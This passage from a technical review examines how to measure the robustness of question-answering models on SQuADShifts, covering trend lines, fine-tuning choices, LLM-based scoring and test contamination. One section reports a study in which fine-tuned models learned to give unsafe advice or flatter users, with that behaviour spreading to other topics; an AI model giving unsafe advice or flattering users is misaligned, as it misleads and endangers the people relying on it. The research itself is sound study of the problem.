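The evidence on zero-shot models was mixed too. In sentiment analysis and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, zero-shot models were on or below the line for models fine-tuned with prompts. The prompts improved robustness only when training examples were few, and the advantage had disappeared by about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for the sentence task. Liu and colleagues didn't run this comparison on extractive question answering, because the BERT models they used can't easily answer such questions from a prompt. Their results therefore don't contradict the 2022 finding about in-context learning, but they are a reason not to extend it to every language task.

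### Where averages and single runs mislead

An average over 15 unlike datasets can hide whether a method helps on a particular kind of text. If a method gains 15 points on one dataset and nothing on the other 14, its average rises by 1 point, the same as if it had gained 1 point on every dataset. In the study by Awadalla and colleagues, only two of the 15 datasets consist of posts or reviews, so the average mostly reflects performance on other kinds of text.

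Three of their datasets departed clearly from the overall pattern:

- On New-Wiki, every model scored almost the same as on SQuAD, so there was hardly any room for a method to improve robustness.
- On SearchQA, gains on SQuAD carried over less than usual for fine-tuned models. Zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage either, apart from the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B.
- On DROP, which has many questions that need arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that. A single straight line would make strong models look unusually robust and middling ones unusually fragile.

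Random variation between training runs is another problem. Most fine-tuned models in the study were trained only once, and a different order of training questions can change a result. The researchers trained RoBERTa-Large six times with different question orders and different starting weights for the span-marking layer, and its average effective robustness hardly changed. This suggests that random variation has little effect on the average over 15 datasets, where random gains and losses partly cancel out, but it could still explain a claimed gain of one or two points on Amazon reviews alone.

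Training a model of this kind takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it several times. Štefánik and colleagues trained each of their 11 question-answering models in under 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They also used results on SQuAD's validation set to decide when to stop training, which is the right approach for a robustness test. If a researcher tunes a new method on Amazon reviews but the baseline on SQuAD, the method will look more robust than it is.

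The baseline is also uncertain when few models score close to the model being judged. XLNet, XLNet-123 and XLNet-123++, at the top of the 2020 testbed, all score about 95 on SQuAD, but Miller and colleagues measured 81.7, 85.7 and 87.2 for them on Amazon. Delphi would seem to gain 6 points if XLNet were the only baseline, but half a point if XLNet-123++ were.

A good way to test a new method is to fine-tune the same pretrained network with and without it, using several amounts of SQuAD data and at least three random seeds for each. The researcher could then compare the two versions' scores on each test set at points where their SQuAD scores match. If the method's advantage on Reddit is larger than the differences between seeds, it probably isn't due to chance.

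### Fine-tuning only some of the layers

The robustness experiments from 2019 to 2022 used models that are now several generations old. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, though it mainly studies how bad behaviour spreads from one topic to another after fine-tuning. For example, a model that learns to give unsafe medical advice may also start to give unsafe advice about home repairs. The paper plots the rate of such behaviour on the training topic against the rate on another topic and finds straight lines on the probit scale, much like those for SQuAD scores.

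They also fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,048 SQuAD examples and tested it on SQuADShifts. Of the 22 resulting lines, 16 fit well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. The lines were generally steeper when the researchers updated layers near the network's input rather than near its output.

A steeper slope is better for question answering because more of the improvement on SQuAD carries over to other test sets. Suppose an untuned model scores 80 on SQuAD and 70 on Reddit, and fine-tuning raises its SQuAD score to 90, a gain of 0.44 on the probit scale. The Reddit score rises to about 82 if the slope is 0.9 and to about 78 if it is 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the choice of layers could matter more than any of the methods in the 2022 study.

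In the main experiments on unsafe advice, changing the LoRA settings or penalising large weights altered the slopes for the same Qwen model by at most 0.13, which fits the earlier finding that LoRA makes little difference to robustness. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with updating all of them. A shallow slope is desirable here because it means unsafe advice spreads less. But when the researchers trained models to flatter users, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

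It is also unclear how often updating only the early layers beats ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. In one experiment on unsafe advice, the slope for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was 1.15 with only the first three layers updated and 0.82 with all layers updated. In another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a slope of about 0.77 either way.

Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether a line fitted to some models predicts the results of another, as any estimate of effective robustness assumes. For unsafe advice, the lines fitted to all five models had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, but when the researchers left out one model and predicted its results from the others, the median $R^2$ was only 0.67. Even when a line fits the baseline models well, a new model's distance from it may not come from its training method.

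The SQuADShifts experiment used only 256 questions from each test set. Judging by the spread of BERT-Large Baseline's scores on Amazon, a single F1 score then has a margin of error of about ±4 points. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise if every run answers the same questions, but a difference of one or two points would still be hard to detect. The full test sets would narrow this margin to less than a point.

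## Testing prompted language models on these sets

A prompted language model receives a passage, a question and an instruction, and generates its answer one token at a time. It can use words that aren't in the passage, put the right answer inside a long sentence or reply that the passage contains no answer. The leaderboard models could only mark where an answer started and ended in the passage. They had also learned from fine-tuning how much of a phrase SQuAD's crowdworkers usually highlight. A prompted model has only the instruction to indicate how much to include, unless its training data included SQuAD. A lower score on Amazon reviews can therefore reflect how the model words its answers or what it memorized in training, as well as its reading comprehension.

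### Setting up the test

The prompt should ask for only a span copied from the passage, and a fixed output format also helps. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested five language models on 10,000 development questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 5,010 have no answer in their passage. Each model had to return a record with one field for the question's identifier and one for the answer, with an empty list meaning "no answer", so a program could read every reply. The researchers chose the wording in a pilot that compared three hand-written prompts with several optimised by software. The best prompt scored 69.6 EM and 80.7 F1. The 11-point gap suggests that many answers still had a few words too many or too few.

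Every question in SQuADShifts has an answer in its passage, so the prompt shouldn't offer the option to decline, and a refusal should count as wrong. The prompt's wording is best chosen on SQuAD's training questions and then kept fixed. If someone adjusts it on the Amazon reviews, a good score there may only reflect the adjustment. With a sample of 1,000 questions from a set, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the full sets are worth running if the expected differences are small.

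### How a correct sentence loses points

The reference answer to the New York Times question about the family's sports team is "baseball". Suppose a model replies, "Their family could almost have fielded its own baseball team." The reply is correct and has ten words. One of them is in the reference, so precision is 1/10 and recall is 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

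If a reply of $n$ words contains the whole reference answer of $m$ words plus other words, its EM is 0 and its F1 is $2m/(m+n)$. For example, a ten-word reply that contains a three-word reference gets an F1 of 0.46. A wordy model therefore loses more F1 on a test set with shorter reference answers, even if it finds the answers equally well in both sets, and this loss could be mistaken for an effect of the new text.

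A correct answer can also score low because it paraphrases the reference. In an example from Sekharan and colleagues about the travelling salesman problem, one reference is "round trip through all sites in Milan" and a longer one adds the limit of 10 km. A model that answered "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" would be right, but its EM would be 0 and its best F1 across the references would be 0.57.

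Some researchers instead use inclusion match, which counts a reply as correct if it contains any reference answer word for word. The baseball sentence passes, but the Milan paraphrase still fails. Inclusion match also gives full marks to a model that copies the entire passage, so replies need a length limit.

### Using a second model as the judge

A second language model can decide whether a reply means the same as the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with people on four reading datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP but not SQuAD. Eight open models answered 161 questions each, and one author marked each of the 1,288 replies as correct or incorrect. The table gives the correlation between each scoring method and these marks, averaged over the eight models.

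| Scoring method | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1, with 0.5 as the pass mark | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge, without the passage | 0.91 |

The judges clearly agree with people better than F1 does, but the figure for exact match (EM) probably understates its agreement. None of the marked replies from Llama 3.1 70B matched its reference exactly, although the model scored 61.0 EM on the whole of one of the four datasets. The marked sample must therefore contain unusually few exact matches. The models also reasoned in writing before answering, which encourages long replies. EM should agree better with people when a model is told to copy a span.

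The judge's reliability also depends on the kind of answer. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.90 when the answer was a number and 0.35 when it was a job, though the second figure comes from only nine questions. When the reference was "actor" and a model listed five professions, the judge accepted the reply but the human marker didn't. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of their original 200 questions because the reference answer was wrong. SQuADShifts has faulty references too, and a judge that compares replies with references will repeat such errors.

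Ho and colleagues found little tendency for judges to favour their own answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own non-matching reply when all six other judges rejected it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in under 1% for the three other models they tested.

More recent work points to similar levels of agreement on other kinds of question. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Pairs of human graders reached 0.80, and 27 of 54 model judges came close enough to count as human-like. In *ListQA* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded items in lists written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. It agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, with a kappa of 0.79.

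The judge's instructions can still change which model ranks first. Sekharan and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grade the replies that failed exact match. In one version it was given only the reference answers and the reply, and in the other it was given the passage, the question and the reply, but no references. The scores below cover all 10,000 questions, with automatic full credit for exact matches and for correctly declining to answer.

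| Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| With credit for matching a reference's meaning | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| With credit for support in the passage | 98.0 | 98.0 |

On answerable questions, Claude gave 888 replies that didn't match a reference. The judge accepted 95% of them when it checked them against the passage, but only 35% when it compared them with the references. Most of the difference comes from replies that add or omit something relative to the reference.

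The passage-based scores may be too high. The judge also accepted over 90% of the replies to questions that SQuAD 2.0 lists as unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge is lenient, and no human graders checked which explanation is right.

For SQuADShifts, the best compromise is to ask the model for a copied span, report EM and F1, and send only the non-matching replies to a judge that is given the references. Ho and colleagues found that judging only these replies gives nearly the same totals as judging every reply. Having people grade a few hundred replies from each source would show whether the judge is as reliable on reviews as on Wikipedia. The three readers' 2020 scores are F1 scores, so judged scores are comparable with them only if the same judge also grades the readers' answers.

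### Scores of recent models

Nobody appears to have published scores for the newest language models on the four SQuADShifts sets. The closest recent test is *SAGE-QA*, whose passages all come from Wikipedia. The published counts give these exact-match scores on the 4,990 answerable questions, where a model could still lose points by declining to answer:

| Model | Prompted, no examples | After fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 |
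|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 93.8 |

After one pass through 87,000 training questions, a model with 8 billion parameters beats Claude by 15 points. It is unlikely to be the better reader, since exact match rewards its practice in SQuAD's style of answer. Memorization may also contribute. The fine-tuned Llama models score higher than LUKE, which reached 90.2 EM on SQuAD 1.1's hidden test, and SQuAD's development answers have been public for years. Sekharan and colleagues kept their training and test questions separate, but the models could still have seen the answers during pretraining.

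For comparison, *SAGE-QA* cites a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.4 EM and 67 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. The prompts and questions differ, so better reading comprehension may explain only part of the improvement since then.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. Fine-tuned models such as BERT lost at most 1% of their F1 across all the edited SQuAD 1.1 passages. The researchers then found questions that such models got wrong because of the edits, and tested newer models on 234 of them with no solved examples in the prompt. Between the original and edited passages, GPT-4o's inclusion match score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's fell from 92.3% to 81.6%.

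GPT-4o's loss is 17 questions. Human checkers found that 14% of similar examples from SQuAD 2.0 were invalid after the edit. At that rate, about 33 of the 234 questions would be invalid, more than enough to account for the loss. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary edits confuse GPT-4o.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters with Mistral-7B, which saw a few solved examples in its prompt. No reading-comprehension model both scored above 90 F1 on its own source and stayed close to that on the others. The best NewsQA score among the stronger models was 66.6, about 25 points below that model's score on its own source. People scored only 69.4 on NewsQA, which means much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions.

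This evidence does not show how current prompted models perform on posts and reviews. The prompted models that Awadalla and colleagues tested on SQuADShifts in 2022 are several generations old.

### What "in-distribution" means without SQuAD training

The horizontal axis of the trend plot shows each model's SQuAD score. For a model trained on SQuAD, this is its score on questions from the same source as its training data. For a prompted model that never trained on SQuAD, the dataset is another unfamiliar test, like the Reddit set. The score then reflects how well the model answers crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia and how closely it follows their style of answer. If the model's web training text included SQuAD, the score also reflects memorization, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can easily determine how much.

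A prompted model can therefore look robust because it is wordy. Suppose a model finds the same answers as BERT-Large Baseline, which scores 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon, but adds enough words to halve its F1 on every question. It would score about 46 on SQuAD and 40 on Amazon. The two-model probit line that gave Delphi's effective robustness predicts only 25 on Amazon for a model with 46 on SQuAD. The wordy model would seem to gain about 16 points in effective robustness, although its answers are no better than BERT's. This could explain some of the advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found for zero-shot models.

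The choice of horizontal axis can even reverse which models look more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection, with others trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the researchers plotted scores on a new test set against ImageNet scores, but the ImageNet models did when the horizontal axis was scores on a YFCC test set.

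Their remedy is to predict the new score from both old scores at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat y) = w_1 \operatorname{logit}(x_1) + w_2 \operatorname{logit}(x_2) + b$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a model's scores on the two familiar test sets, and $\hat y$ is its predicted score on the new one. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$ are fitted by least squares. In another comparison, between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on the small-image collection CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one new test set shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6.

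The same method could compare a model trained on SQuAD with one trained on NewsQA, given enough models to fit the plane. It is hard to apply to a general language model, because no single test set represents everything on the web.

Researchers can still compare two prompted models on the same set, or one model's scores on New-Wiki and Amazon, provided they keep the prompt and scoring rule the same. New-Wiki is again a better baseline than SQuAD. If a model scores 6 points lower on Amazon than on New-Wiki and practised readers score 0.3 lower, the model has a real weakness on reviews under that prompt, but the gap doesn't show which part of its training is responsible.

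### Checking whether a model has seen the test

SQuADShifts has been public since 2020, and all its passages date from 2016 or earlier. A current model's training data could include a passage, its questions or the marked answers, and each would help the model in a different way. Training data normally includes Wikipedia articles, but if it included the answer file, the test would be worthless.

If a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for test passages. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut each SQuAD passage into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at every word. They counted a passage as contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in a collection of training text. Of 1,000 SQuAD passages, 2.8% were contaminated in the Pile, a collection from 2020, and 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, a much larger one. The rates in two web crawls from early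 2025 were 2.7% and 33.0%.

These figures concern passages, not questions with their answers. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a match may come from one of those copies rather than from the dataset. The search also misses passages with small changes in wording or capitalization. For SQuADShifts, searching for the questions would be more informative, because they rarely occur outside copies of the dataset. The search would have to use shorter pieces of text, since a SQuAD-style question is barely longer than 50 characters.

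When a model's training data is secret, the developer's description of it may help a little. Gupta and colleagues relied on Mistral's statement that its instruction data left out the standard training collections. By contrast, Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google, had trained on all but one of the datasets they used in another test, so "zero-shot" doesn't always mean that a model is new to the task.

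A more direct check is to ask the questions without their passages. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* and removed every question that a model could answer this way. A model may have learned a fact about a Wikipedia subject from elsewhere, so a correct answer on SQuAD doesn't prove that it memorised the test. The check is more informative on Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. For example, a model can't infer from general knowledge how many months a particular buyer's frying pan lasted, so if it often gives the right number without the review, it was probably trained on the review or the answer file.

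A model might do better on a familiar passage even when it hasn't memorised the answer. Wu and colleagues gave eight open models edited Wikipedia passages and measured how closely each passage resembled the version in the model's training data. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy fell by about 8 points on average for each drop of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edits hadn't simply made the questions unanswerable. These models have at most 13 billion weights and were weaker than the best of their time, so it is unclear whether a current model would lose any accuracy.

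### Collecting passages the models can't have seen

The safest test uses passages that people wrote after the model's training data ends. A researcher could follow SQuAD's protocol with reviews and posts from the past few months, plus recent Wikipedia articles as a new control. The articles should cover new subjects, because a recent revision of an old article may repeat text from the model's training data. Chatbots may have written some passages from 2026, particularly reviews, and crowdworkers may use chatbots to write the questions. The answers should stay private, as Stanford's test answers did, or later models may be trained on them.

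Running the same models on the old New-Wiki set as well would help measure contamination. Suppose a model scores 94 on New-Wiki and 88 on the new Wikipedia questions, while people score 92 and 91. The model loses five points more than people do, which could be due partly to memorization of the old set and partly to unfamiliar subjects in the new one. If the extra loss disappears when the researcher removes the questions the model can answer without a passage, memorization or prior knowledge is the likelier cause.
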